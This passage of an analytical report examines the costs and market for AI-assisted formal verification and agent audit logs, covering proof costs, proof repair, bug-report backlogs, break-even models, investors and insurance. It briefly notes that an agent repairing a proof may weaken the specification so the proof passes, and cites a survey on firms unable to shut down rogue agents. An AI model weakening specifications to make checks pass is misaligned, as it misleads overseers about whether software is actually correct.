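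Even $5,400 is little compared with the wages of three specialists for five months. But the comparison leaves out the researchers' own time, including the time they spent building and tuning CryptoProver on this same library. They expect a large reduction in human effort but acknowledge that their figures don't measure it. Two of them are affiliated with &Truth, a startup developing automated verification. The result is good evidence that computing costs for this kind of proof are low, but it doesn't show that $500 of computing can replace five months of expert work.

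### Other published costs

Several other projects report what they paid for model use. *Specula* (2026) describes a system that writes TLA+ models of existing software and looks for bugs by model checking, an automatic search through the states a model can reach. *SpecAgent* (2026) generates specifications for C programs and tests them with the verifier Frama-C. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) is about mathematics rather than software, but it shows what a long project can cost.

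| Project | Work done | Recorded model cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Internal specifications and proofs for curve25519-dalek | $467 |
| Sun and colleagues | Proofs for chacha20, a small encryption library | $4.14 |
| *Specula* | Modelling and checking one system, across 48 systems | $19–168, median $57 |
| *SpecAgent* | Specifications for one program | $0.62 |
| *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* | A large body of mathematics in nearly five months | $20,206 |

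None of these figures includes salaries. The mathematics total also leaves out some model use that a flat-rate subscription covered. *SpecAgent* compares its cost with the five calendar months that people spent specifying and verifying a parser for security certificates. This comparison has the same problem as the Signal comparison.

### Writing and reviewing the specification

Models can draft specifications for less than a dollar, but one inferred from code may repeat the code's mistakes. For chacha20, Sun and colleagues wrote the specification themselves from the published standard and validated it separately. The proofs then took 15 minutes.

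A good specification also reduces the number of tokens a model uses. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), agents fixed real software issues and proved their fixes correct. Claude Opus 4.8 used about 389,000 input tokens per resolved issue when given a specification, compared with 517,000 without one. Once the agent had the specification, requiring a proof as well changed its token use by less than 6%.

June Andronick and Gerwin Klein worked on seL4 and now run the verification company Proofcraft. According to Inc. Russia, they warn that having AI write specifications can give developers a false sense of security. Their business depends on expert verification, but the evidence on vacuous specifications supports their warning. People are probably still needed most for reviewing specifications.

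### Finding and checking the proof

The labor needed to find proofs has fallen the most. The company behind the Monad blockchain spent four person-weeks on a Rocq proof in July 2025. According to a guess on category.xyz, agents could now do over 95% of that proof, which would cut the time to less than a week.

*Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can lower the cost further by saving expensive reasoning for hard proof obligations. Most obligations are routine, and the system sends these to ordinary automation, which requires no model. The few hard ones, such as finding the right loop invariant, usually decide whether the whole proof succeeds. The system also looks for lemmas that several proofs can share. It reduced costs by up to 30.9% compared with the strongest competing system.

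Checking a proof takes only computer time, but the amount varies greatly. In one of Sun and colleagues' runs, the verifier took 19% of the active proving time and the agent took the rest. For the liblzma decoder, checking was slow enough to hold up the agents. Running four jobs in parallel cut one of Sun and colleagues' workloads from 74 minutes to 23, though this reduces waiting time, not computation. The combined result also needs a new check. In one case, lemmas that were valid separately turned out to depend on one another circularly.

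### Repairing proofs after a change

A proof can stop passing even if the program hasn't changed. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes how an executive at AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, returned to a proof about memory operations that he had written seven years earlier. The code was still correct, but the latest prover no longer accepted the proof. Automatic provers use rules of thumb to choose which steps to try, so a new version may make most proofs easier but fail on a few that used to pass.

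Ochem estimated that the repair would take several days of focused work and kept putting it off. An AI agent did it in about an hour with a few high-level hints, and most of that time was spent running the prover. The original file contained assertions explaining why the code was correct, which helped the agent a lot. This is one favourable example from a vendor, but an agent also repaired the CompCert proof after making substantial changes to the compiler.

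Changes to verified code used to take much more work. According to Klein et al., small optimisations to seL4 took a day to write and two or three days to verify. A redesign of the scheduler, which decides what runs next, required nine person-months of proof work. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify because it broke assumptions throughout the kernel. Long audits can also discourage updates. Inc. Russia reports that they make Apple cautious about changing a cryptographic library it has verified.

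A change to a program can break its proof even if it doesn't change what the program does. If a programmer moves a few lines into a helper function, a proof script that depends on their old position may fail. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) proposes measuring this with a proof survival rate, the fraction of such changes after which the same proof still passes. Most benchmarks test a proof only once, so they can't measure this rate.

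AI-written proofs may be more fragile than human ones. In a comparison by Sun and colleagues, the agent's proofs had 16% fewer lines than the human ones but relied on the solver for nonlinear arithmetic 409 times, against 92 times in the human version. These steps can fail unpredictably, and the error often doesn't show which one went wrong. This matters less if an agent can repair the proof for a few dollars, but somebody must check that the agent hasn't weakened the specification to do so.

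### Slower or simpler code

Verified code can be slower because developers avoid optimisations that are hard to prove correct. In seL4, sending a message through the fastest verified path took 227 processor cycles, about 21% more than the 188 cycles of the best unverified version. Klein et al. saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version, but the small gain might not justify the work.

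The effect on interrupts was larger. The team accepted worst-case delays about ten times as long as seemed achievable, because shorter delays would have required the kernel to pause in the middle of complex operations, and each pause would have added conditions that were hard to prove. If proofs took less work, developers should be more willing to attempt this kind of optimisation. Verification doesn't always require changes to the code. Sun and colleagues left the executable code of both their libraries unchanged.

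### The value of stating the rule

A company that wants fewer bugs could also pay for fuzzing or have an AI review its code. Anthropic's test on the 21 known logic bugs gives the best comparison. The model had three runs per bug with each method. A bug counted as found only if the model produced an input for which the faulty and corrected programs behaved differently. Help Net Security reports these results for Claude Mythos 5:

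| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found with the broken rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution directed by a model | 0 | 13, of which the engine confirmed 2 |

Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of particular values and uses a solver to find inputs that make the program follow each path. Here the model found the 13 bugs by reading the source code, so the symbolic execution engine contributed little.

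Supplying the rule mattered far more than the choice between code review and informal proofs. The two methods differed by three bugs without the rule and by one with it. A team that writes down its program's rules can therefore get much of the benefit from ordinary AI review, without proving anything.

The test probably overstates how much a team would gain, because the researchers supplied the rule that each bug broke. A team writing a specification has to state many rules without knowing which one matters. Newer models are also better at inferring rules. Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the bugs by reviewing the code without being given a rule. It may have recalled some of them, but it found five of the nine bugs that no model had recognised in a recall test, while Claude Opus 4.5 had found one of those nine.

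More rigorous methods cost more. In five systems, *Specula* cost 4.8 to 37 times as much as a plain agent looking for bugs, though it averaged only about $51 per module. Code also still needs testing after a proof. Will Wilson, who heads the testing company Antithesis, told Inc. Russia that the company had spent millions of dollars on formal verification and that its own tests then found more faults.

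### The backlog of bug reports

AI has made bug reports so easy to produce that people can't keep up with them. In November, Infosecurity Magazine (2026) published an analysis of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic's models search for vulnerabilities in other organisations' software. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compiled the analysis from Anthropic's public data.

| Stage | Number |
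|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities that Anthropic counts as found | 37,966 |
| Entries in its public tracking list | 7,349 |
| Entries that were real and not duplicates | 5,276 |
| Publicly fixed | 217 |

The fixes amount to about 0.6% of the findings and 4% of the confirmed, distinct ones. Normal delay explains some of this gap, but only 15 more fixes appeared between September and November. Anthropic said in October that the bottleneck was its limited human capacity to validate findings. At two hours each, assessing the roughly 30,600 findings outside the tracking list would take one person about 35 years.

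Some of that work falls on volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, analysed 34 of the 45 reports he had received. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities. Models also misjudge how serious a bug is. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that outside reviewers upheld only one of eight "Critical" ratings. In one case, the model had not accounted for the fact that an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential.

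Machine-checkable results reduce this work. A maintainer can run a crashing input and see the fault within seconds, and if a parser is proven never to crash, maintainers don't have to investigate reports of crashes the proof rules out. But people still have to decide whether a real fault matters in practice, and then fix it without breaking anything else. Many logic bugs don't cause a crash, so someone must first confirm that the program broke a rule its developers intended. Anthropic could skip this step in its test only because it already had the corrected versions.

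### What logs cost

Suppose the shop's agent handles 2,000 refunds a day with ten tool calls each, and the full record of each call takes 20 kilobytes. The log grows by 400 megabytes a day, or 146 gigabytes a year. At two cents per gigabyte per month, a typical price for basic cloud storage, keeping a year's records for another year costs about $35. Services that make logs searchable charge much more, but storage would still be a minor expense.

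Storing every full request can make logs much larger, because an agent usually resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. If each of 100 steps adds four kilobytes, storing only the new text takes 400 kilobytes, while storing every full request takes about 20 megabytes, or 50 times as much. The logging software can avoid this duplication by storing each piece of text once and referring to it by its hash.

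**Delay.** A gateway that waits for the log to confirm an entry typically adds a few milliseconds. Two five-millisecond writes per action would slow an agent that takes three seconds per step by about 0.3%. Outages are a bigger problem, because a gateway that requires a log entry for every action stops whenever the log is down. A log that works 99.9% of the time would halt refunds for almost nine hours a year. Cryptographically proving which model wrote a reply adds far more overhead than logging, multiplying GPU time by about 72 in FlashProve's tests.

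Checking 2% of the shop's refunds by hand, at three minutes each, takes a reviewer two hours a day. At $60 an hour, that is about $44,000 a year, more than a thousand times the cost of storage. Investigations can cost far more per record. METR used about $400,000 in computing credits to have AI read 1,300 transcripts, or roughly $300 each, and people still had to check the AI's conclusions.

**Exposure of sensitive data.** A complete log puts customers' details, and sometimes passwords, in one place where an intruder might find them. If keeping the log raises the yearly chance of a $2 million data breach by half a percentage point, the expected cost is $10,000 a year. Removing secrets before logging and deleting old content reduce this cost.

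### A break-even calculation

Whether verification is worth its price depends on how much it reduces expected losses. Let L be the size of a possible loss, p₀ its yearly chance without verification, p₁ its yearly chance with verification, and T the number of years the software stays in use. The value of verification is approximately

V = L × (p₀ − p₁) × T

If verification cuts the yearly chance of a $2 million loss from 3% to 0.5%, it saves an expected $50,000 a year, or $250,000 over five years. The result is very sensitive to the inputs:

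| Change to the example | Value of verification |
|---|---|
| None | $250,000 |
| The possible loss is $20 million | $2,500,000 |
| The chance was only 1% to begin with | $50,000 |
| Verification lowers the chance only to 2% | $100,000 |
| The company replaces the software after two years | $100,000 |
| Future savings count for 8% less each year | About $200,000 |
| Repairing the proof costs $20,000 a year | $150,000 |

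At seL4's original cost of $362 per line, $250,000 would pay for about 690 lines of verified code, or about 1,970 at the $127 per line the team expected for a repeat. If agents can find the proof for $5,000 in computing costs, and an expert who costs $200,000 a year spends three months on the specification and review, the total is $55,000 regardless of the code's length. That is well worth paying in the original example, but not if the chance of a loss was only 1% to begin with.

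The reduction in risk is the hardest input to estimate. A proof can prevent only the failures its theorem covers. If two thirds of the risk comes from unverified code, stolen passwords or a mistaken specification, even a perfect proof lowers a 3% risk only to 2%.

A company should also compare verification with the next-best option rather than with doing nothing. Suppose an AI review against the same written rules costs $10,000 and lowers the chance from 3% to 1%. The review is worth $200,000 over five years, and a proof that lowers the chance further to 0.5% adds only $50,000. But the company would already have paid for part of the specification during the review, so the proof would cost less than $55,000.

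Logs mostly make losses smaller rather than less likely, because they help people notice a problem sooner and work out what to repair. If the chance of a loss stays at 3% a year and good records cut the average loss from $2 million to $1.5 million, they save an expected $15,000 a year, or $75,000 over five years. That easily covers storage but not a reviewer at $44,000 a year. To justify the expense, the reviewer would also have to catch enough everyday mistakes.

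In all these figures, a 3% chance of losing $2 million counts the same as a certain loss of $60,000. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost $2 million has good reason to pay more than $60,000 to avoid that risk.

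## Whether buyers will pay for verified correctness

Companies may not buy verification even when it is worth more to them than it costs. Investors have put more than $570 million into five companies that offer it, but that doesn't show that customers are buying, because investors are paying for the chance of future sales. Customers who do buy proofs might not pay more for them than for good testing.

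### What investors have paid for

| Company | Funding reported | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | $295 million in three rounds, the last in November 2025 at a $1.45 billion valuation | A US fusion laboratory; chip makers are testing the product |
| Axiom Math | $200 million in March 2026 at a $1.6 billion valuation | None named |
| &Truth | $70 million in October 2026 | None named |
| Theorem | $6 million | Anthropic, as a research partner |
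| Sequent | $2.2 million in November 2026 | Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange |

According to The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026), Axiom had about 20 employees when it raised its money, so investors valued it at about $80 million per employee. The company began by working on mathematics problems. A partner at Menlo Ventures, one of its investors, said there were "early signs" that technology like Axiom's could help find bugs in code. Axiom's big announcement in November was again about mathematics. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that its agents had translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebra and geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean.

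Investors can accept such a valuation without thinking success is likely. A price of $1.6 billion makes sense to someone who sees a 10% chance that the company will be worth $16 billion and a 90% chance that it will be worth nothing.

The reports on these rounds give no revenue figures. *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* (Kim, 2026) reports that &Truth did not name its investors or disclose a valuation. The company says AI makes verification at least 100 times faster and that its own automation adds another factor of 100, which together would be a factor of 10,000. The announcement included no benchmark results to support this.

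Harmonic has come closer to selling a product. It has raised rounds of $75 million, $100 million and $120 million (SVDaily, *Harmonic Raises $120 Million Series C*, 2025). In October 2026 it extended its Aristotle model from mathematics to C programs and chip designs, with usage-based pricing (Soni, *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*). The fusion laboratory DIII-D said Aristotle had rebuilt part of its reactor-control software in four hours. Inc. Russia reports that chip makers, including Nvidia, are testing the product. These tests don't show that chip makers will buy it, and Nvidia's interest is not independent evidence of demand because its venture-capital arm is an investor in Harmonic.

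Curve, the only named customer that is clearly paying, buys from Sequent, the smallest of the five companies. *London startup Sequent raises $2.2M to mathematically prove code safe* (Dina, 2026) describes how this came about. Charles Cooper, now Sequent's chief executive, leads development of Vyper, a programming language for the Ethereum blockchain. In 2021 he accidentally introduced a flaw into its compiler, and in July 2023 attackers used the flaw to take more than $60 million from Curve and other projects. Sequent has since proved, for one type of Curve's pools of deposits, that no sequence of actions lets a user take more than a set limit from depositors. Curve had already suffered a very expensive failure of the kind that proofs can address, so its purchase is weak evidence about whether companies that haven't would pay.

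### Who already buys or builds proofs

Chip makers have used formal verification for decades because they can't fix a mistake in a finished chip with a software update. In 1994, users of Intel's Pentium processor discovered that it got some divisions wrong, and Intel set aside $475 million to cover the cost. Intel then used proofs much more for arithmetic circuits. Axiomise (2026), which sells verification tools for chips, likewise argues that a bug found late at best requires a software workaround that slows the chip down, and at worst forces the company to manufacture a new version.

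Even so, chip makers buy proofs alongside very large amounts of testing. According to Evertiq's *Siemens accelerates AI chip verification with Nvidia technology* (2026), Nvidia used Siemens hardware to run tens of trillions of cycles of a chip design within a few days, before the chip was built. A chip running at two billion cycles a second would complete 30 trillion cycles in about four hours. A proof about one circuit can cover states that the chip wouldn't reach in that time.

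Cloud providers and other large technology companies mostly do their own verification. Amazon Web Services has used TLA+ to check how its DynamoDB database copies data and survives faults, according to Thoughtworks' *Formal verification*. It also employs Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, as a vice president (Lorica, 2026, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*). Slides from Lean describe two more projects. Microsoft is verifying its cryptographic library, SymCrypt, as its engineers wrote it, and the proofs must be kept current with new optimisations for particular processors. Google's team for zerocopy, a Rust library, is building a tool that lets developers write Lean specifications in code comments. The tool is meant for "unsafe" Rust, the parts of a program where the compiler's usual memory checks don't apply, which account for about two thirds of vulnerabilities in Rust software.

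These companies clearly think proofs are worth paying for, but they pay their own employees to produce them. Their spending is good evidence that verification is useful, but it only weakly suggests that a startup can sell it to them.

Cryptographic libraries are another natural market, because published standards already define what the code should compute. Cryspen began working with Signal in 2023, when it helped analyse and improve the messenger's first protocol designed to resist quantum computers. The two worked together on the next protocol from initial design to code, according to Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*. The Ethereum Foundation wants similar code verified because a bug in one step can silently invalidate every cryptographic proof that a system produces, according to Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*.

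Smart contracts are short programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. The stakes are high because nobody can reverse the transactions, so attackers can usually keep what they take. Certora (2025) writes that projects spend over a year on development and millions of dollars on audits. Certora sells to these projects, and its figure covers audits in general, so we can't infer from it what anyone pays for proofs. In February 2025 the company made its prover free, which suggests it expects to earn more from expert help than from the tool.

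Governments also pay for proofs, partly through research grants. DARPA, the US military's research agency, supported a Carnegie Mellon University team working to help ordinary developers prove their code correct, according to Burns' *Enabling Developers to Write Provably Correct Software*. Galois, which has worked in this field for more than 25 years, concedes in *AI + formal methods* that the cost of proofs could quickly become prohibitive outside the most critical systems.

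Rules about what customers may buy could create more demand than grants do, but few such rules require proofs. The European standard for railway software, EN 50128, highly recommends formal methods at its two highest safety levels but also allows other combinations of techniques. In 1998, Paris opened a driverless metro line whose safety software had been formally verified. Aircraft makers may use proofs in place of some tests, but they don't have to. The US government requires an independent evaluation of many commercial security products before it uses them in national-security systems, but the usual evaluation doesn't require proofs about the code.

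### Proof or better testing

Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more faults with its own tests. The company sells testing, so it benefits from this result. The account in Inc. Russia omits how many faults the tests found, what they were, what the proofs covered, and how many faults verification had already removed. To know whether the money was well spent, we would need to compare what each method found per dollar on the same code. The company's experience does support the weaker claim that a buyer of proofs still needs to test.

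Researchers with no commercial interest have found the same thing. In *An empirical study on the correctness of formally verified distributed systems*, Fonseca and colleagues (2017) read and tested the code of three distributed systems that other researchers had verified. They found 16 bugs, many of them serious, in the specifications, the verification tools and the unverified code around the proofs. They found none in the verified protocols, where unverified systems often have bugs.

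Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* reports bugs in every Raft implementation tested, despite "the investment in formal methods". These bugs broke Raft's main guarantee, that all servers apply the same commands in the same order. This is a strong result for testing, but it doesn't show that proofs about the programs themselves, rather than about Raft's design, would have missed the bugs.

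Testing can also find many of the bugs that verifiers advertise finding. Trail of Bits' *Why fuzzing over formal verification?* (2024) reports that the company's fuzzer, running on an ordinary laptop, found within minutes two well-known bugs that formal verification had found in the financial protocols MakerDAO and Compound. However, the testers already knew that the bugs existed and which rule each one broke. Anthropic's experiment with 21 logic bugs suggests that knowing the rule helps a lot, though mostly in code review and informal proofs.

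AI is improving these alternatives too. In the same experiment, code review without the rule found one bug with Claude Sonnet 4.5, five with Opus 4.5 and 15 with Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security, though memory probably helped the newest model. The experiment also found 316 other bugs in old versions of the software, and Anthropic was reporting 127 of them to maintainers as new. A company that already gets this much from AI review has less reason to pay for a proof.

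Investors have also noticed the demand for testing. Antithesis (2026) reports that it raised $105 million in late 2025 in a round led by one of its customers, the trading firm Jane Street. This is better evidence of demand than a round led by a venture-capital fund, because Jane Street had used the product before investing.

Paying extra for a proof makes the most sense for a program that an attacker will study, such as a pool that holds $100 million. Tests could easily miss the one sequence of transactions that empties the pool, whereas Curve's proven limit applies to every sequence. For other software, a company can often get most of the benefit by writing down its rules and testing the code against them.

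### A market where buyers can't see quality

Buyers may refuse to pay for verified software even when they want it. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof explained how this happens with the example of used cars. Sellers know which cars are good and buyers don't, so buyers offer a price based on the average car, and owners of good cars won't sell at that price.

Suppose that a copy of a verified program is worth $120 to a buyer and costs $100 to make, while an unverified one is worth $80 and costs $60. If buyers can't tell them apart and a share q of the copies is verified, the most they will pay is

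120q + 80(1 − q) = 80 + 40q

Suppose a copy of verified software is worth $120 to buyers and costs $100 to supply, an unverified copy is worth $80, and buyers can't tell them apart. If 40% of copies are verified, buyers offer the average value, $96. Sellers of verified software would lose $4 on every copy, so they leave the market. Buyers then realise that only unverified software remains and offer at most $80. Nobody sells verified software, although buyers would pay more than it costs if they could recognise it.

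Verified sellers can cover their costs only if at least half of the copies are verified, because the price then reaches $100. Even then, the market is unstable because any verified seller could earn more by quietly giving up verification. With 60% verified, for example, the price is $104, and giving up verification would raise a seller's profit from $4 to $44 a copy.

Cheaper proofs don't solve this problem by themselves. If AI cuts the cost of making a verified copy to $65, verified sellers earn $31 at a price of $96 and can stay in the market. But each of them could still save $5 by skipping the proof, and buyers wouldn't notice. The loss to society would also be larger than before, because skipping a proof still takes away $40 of value but now saves only $5 instead of $40.

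A proof that anyone can check changes the outcome. A buyer runs the checker and pays up to $120 if the proof passes, or up to $80 if there is no proof. The seller can then earn up to $55 a copy with a proof and $20 without one. Buyers don't have to trust the seller or know how the seller found the proof.

### When buyers can't judge the specification

This solution assumes that every passing proof is worth the same. But a seller can prove a vacuous specification for perhaps $1. The software then costs the seller $61, is still worth only $80 and comes with a passing proof. If buyers can't read specifications and only 40% of passing proofs are meaningful, buyers are back to offering $96. At that price, a seller with a meaningful proof earns $31 and a seller with a vacuous one earns $35. Sellers therefore have a reason to weaken their specifications, and as more of them do, the "verified" label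 loses its value.

Vempaty and colleagues found faults in AI-written specifications, and Symbolic Software found faults in Cryspen's documentation. Both suggest that this could happen. Even Signal, which knows far more about cryptography than most customers, suffered decryption failures from a bug in the unverified part of a partly verified library.

Several arrangements could help buyers who can't read logic.

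An independent expert, such as an auditor, can read the specification and report what it covers. Least Authority's *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) claims that formal methods are becoming more common in audits as AI tools get better at them. This is weak evidence of a trend because Least Authority sells audits, but auditors are well placed to review specifications. A buyer would still have to choose a good auditor, which is easier than judging a specification because an auditor serves many customers and has a reputation to lose.

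Industries can also agree on standard specifications. A buyer doesn't need to read the formal definition of ML-KEM if experts have checked it once and every library is proved to meet it. The same applies to simple properties such as "never crashes on any file". Standard specifications work poorly for a company's own software, whose rules nobody else shares.

A seller could instead offer to cover buyers' losses from the failures that the proof is supposed to rule out. In the example, unverified software is worth $40 less to a buyer. If that difference comes entirely from expected losses, covering them costs a seller of unverified software $40 a copy and a seller of verified software almost nothing, so only sellers with meaningful proofs can afford to make the offer. The buyer then doesn't need to understand the specification. But software licences usually exclude liability for losses, and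 a small startup could not pay if one bug hit all its customers at once.

### Whether cheaper proofs will bring in customers

In December 2025, Martin Kleppmann argued that for most systems, bugs had cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. He expected language models to make proofs the cheaper option and, by writing so much code, to increase the need for them. He predicted that formal verification would go mainstream "in the foreseeable future", and that the limiting factor would soon be culture rather than technology.

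His argument about costs has held up well, since agents have completed proofs for hundreds of dollars that would once have taken months. There is much less evidence on adoption. A year later, Thoughtworks, a consultancy that rates technologies for its clients, placed TLA+ only in its "Assess" category, for tools it considers worth exploring but doesn't yet recommend for general use. It also said that coding agents had made TLA+ cheaper to use and more valuable. His prediction has no deadline, so one year of slow adoption doesn't refute it.

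Even if he is right, verification companies may not earn much. A proof that costs $467 in computing is hard to sell for $100,000 once customers can run the agent themselves. Certora already gives its prover away, and &Truth plans to release its basic libraries for free. Verified software could therefore become common while the companies that investors have backed fail.

Some buyers accept bugs. According to *Jesse's Notes from the Antithesis BugBash Conference* (Jesse, 2025), Will Wilson, the chief executive of Antithesis, listed several theories of why software has so many, including that "it's economically optimal to tolerate medium-quality software in most circumstances". The rapid adoption of AI coding tools supports this theory. Companies have kept buying the tools, although a Carnegie Mellon University study cited by The Indian Express found that they can lower the quality of code while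 speeding up development. A manager choosing between a new feature and a proof may also pick the feature because it is easier to show to customers.

It is hard to tell from such behaviour whether buyers don't care about correctness or can't recognise it. Akerlof's model predicts low prices for verified software in both cases. Chip makers and cloud providers can judge proofs about their own designs and pay for them, which suggests that the ability to recognise correctness matters. But these companies also lose more from a bug than most buyers do, and that may be why they pay.

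Kleppmann also says demand is weak because users, rather than developers, bear the cost of bugs. This is clearest with free software. Suppose 1,000 companies use a library, and its bugs cost each of them $500 a year. Together they lose $500,000 a year, so a $55,000 proof would pay for itself in about six weeks. But a single company that paid for the whole proof would need 110 years to recover its money, so each waits for another to pay.

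Much of the work to verify and secure open-source software is free to the projects. Theorem offers them free verification. Antithesis' *Open source bug* describes the company's plan to test important open-source projects, many of which depend on unpaid maintainers. Anthropic has put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security, according to TNW (2026). The grants cover fixing vulnerabilities, automating the search for them, and designs that rule out whole classes of attack. These offers may produce a lot of verified code, and they help the donors advertise, but we can't infer from them what users would pay.

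### Attacks, liability and insurance

Sellers' main argument for verification is the threat of AI-driven attacks. Metz reports that leading AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws very quickly, and that verification companies hope to remove the flaws first. Cooper argues that banks and governments have relied on keeping their old code private, and that this protects them less when attackers have AI. If attackers' use of AI tripled the chance of a loss both with and without verification, the proof worth $250,000 in the break-even example would be worth $750,000.

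Some evidence suggests that the threat already affects decisions. In *Formally Verifying OpenVM's Keccak and SHA-2 Circuits*, Sun (2026) gives "the emerging threat landscape" as his company's reason for proving parts of its own blockchain software correct. This is more convincing than a vendor's advertisement because the company is spending its own money.

But not every attack exploits a bug that a proof could rule out. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* cites an attempted intrusion into the water system of Monterrey, Mexico, in which attackers used Claude and GPT models. Whether verified code would have stopped such an intrusion depends on how the attackers get in, since someone with a stolen password doesn't need a bug. Verification also competes for budget with other responses to the threat, such as faster patching, AI review or a language like Rust, which prevents most memory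 errors without a separate proof.

Liability rules could make manufacturers bear more of the losses from faulty software, as the EU's new directive does for injuries and damage to private property. This would weaken the argument that losses fall on others. Manufacturers wouldn't necessarily turn to proofs, though, because they could also test more, buy insurance or avoid risky products.

Insurers could create demand by offering lower premiums for verified software. In the same example, an insurer must charge at least $60,000 a year to cover a 3% chance of losing $2 million, but only $10,000 if verification cuts the chance to 0.5%. If the insurer passed the whole saving on to the customer, the discount would nearly pay for a $55,000 proof in the first year. Insurers also employ specialists who can judge specifications, and most customers don't.

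An insurer can't set a fair discount for verified software without knowing how much a proof reduces the risk. If a proof lowers the yearly chance of a $2 million loss from 3% to 2%, a fair discount is $20,000. Claims data could eventually show the reduction, but few insured companies use verified software. Even if the proofs did nothing, an insurer with 50 such customers would have about a 22% chance of seeing no claims in a year. Insurers already ask applicants for cyber cover about simpler precautions, such as backups and two-step login, which are easier to check and apply to almost every company.

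### Why audit trails may be easier to sell

A company often buys an audit trail because somebody else requires one. Its auditor may ask who approved a payment, a regulator may ask for two years of records, or a large customer may refuse to sign a contract until it has seen an independent report on the company's controls. The company could fail the audit or lose the contract without a log, so it has a reason to buy one even if it doesn't believe the log will prevent losses. Few auditors or customers ask for a formal proof that the company's code is correct.

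Surveys that suggest strong demand for agent audit trails need careful reading. IDC's *The Audit Trail That Doesn't Exist* (2026) states that 60% of security leaders lack basic controls for containing agents and that 35% cannot shut down a rogue agent. It gives no sample size, survey dates or question wording for these figures. IDC's director of content marketing wrote the article, which ends by promoting an IDC product. The article also cites an unnamed industry survey in which most organisations said they couldn't verify what their agents do across business systems, although more than a third had already deployed agents in finance and accounting.

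If these figures are roughly right, many companies lack controls they probably ought to have. But being unable to stop an agent and having no record of what it did are different problems, and neither figure measures what companies would pay to fix them. The finance result could even be evidence of weak demand, since companies used agents on their accounts without waiting for a reliable audit trail.

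Buyers who are trying to meet a requirement tend to pay only for what it requires. A buyer who only wants to comply with the AI Act, for example, has no reason to pay extra for a hash chain, an independent recorder or an outside witness, because the Act doesn't require them. Buyers who expect a dispute with a customer or another company have more reason to pay for these, because the other side may not accept a log that its owner could have changed.
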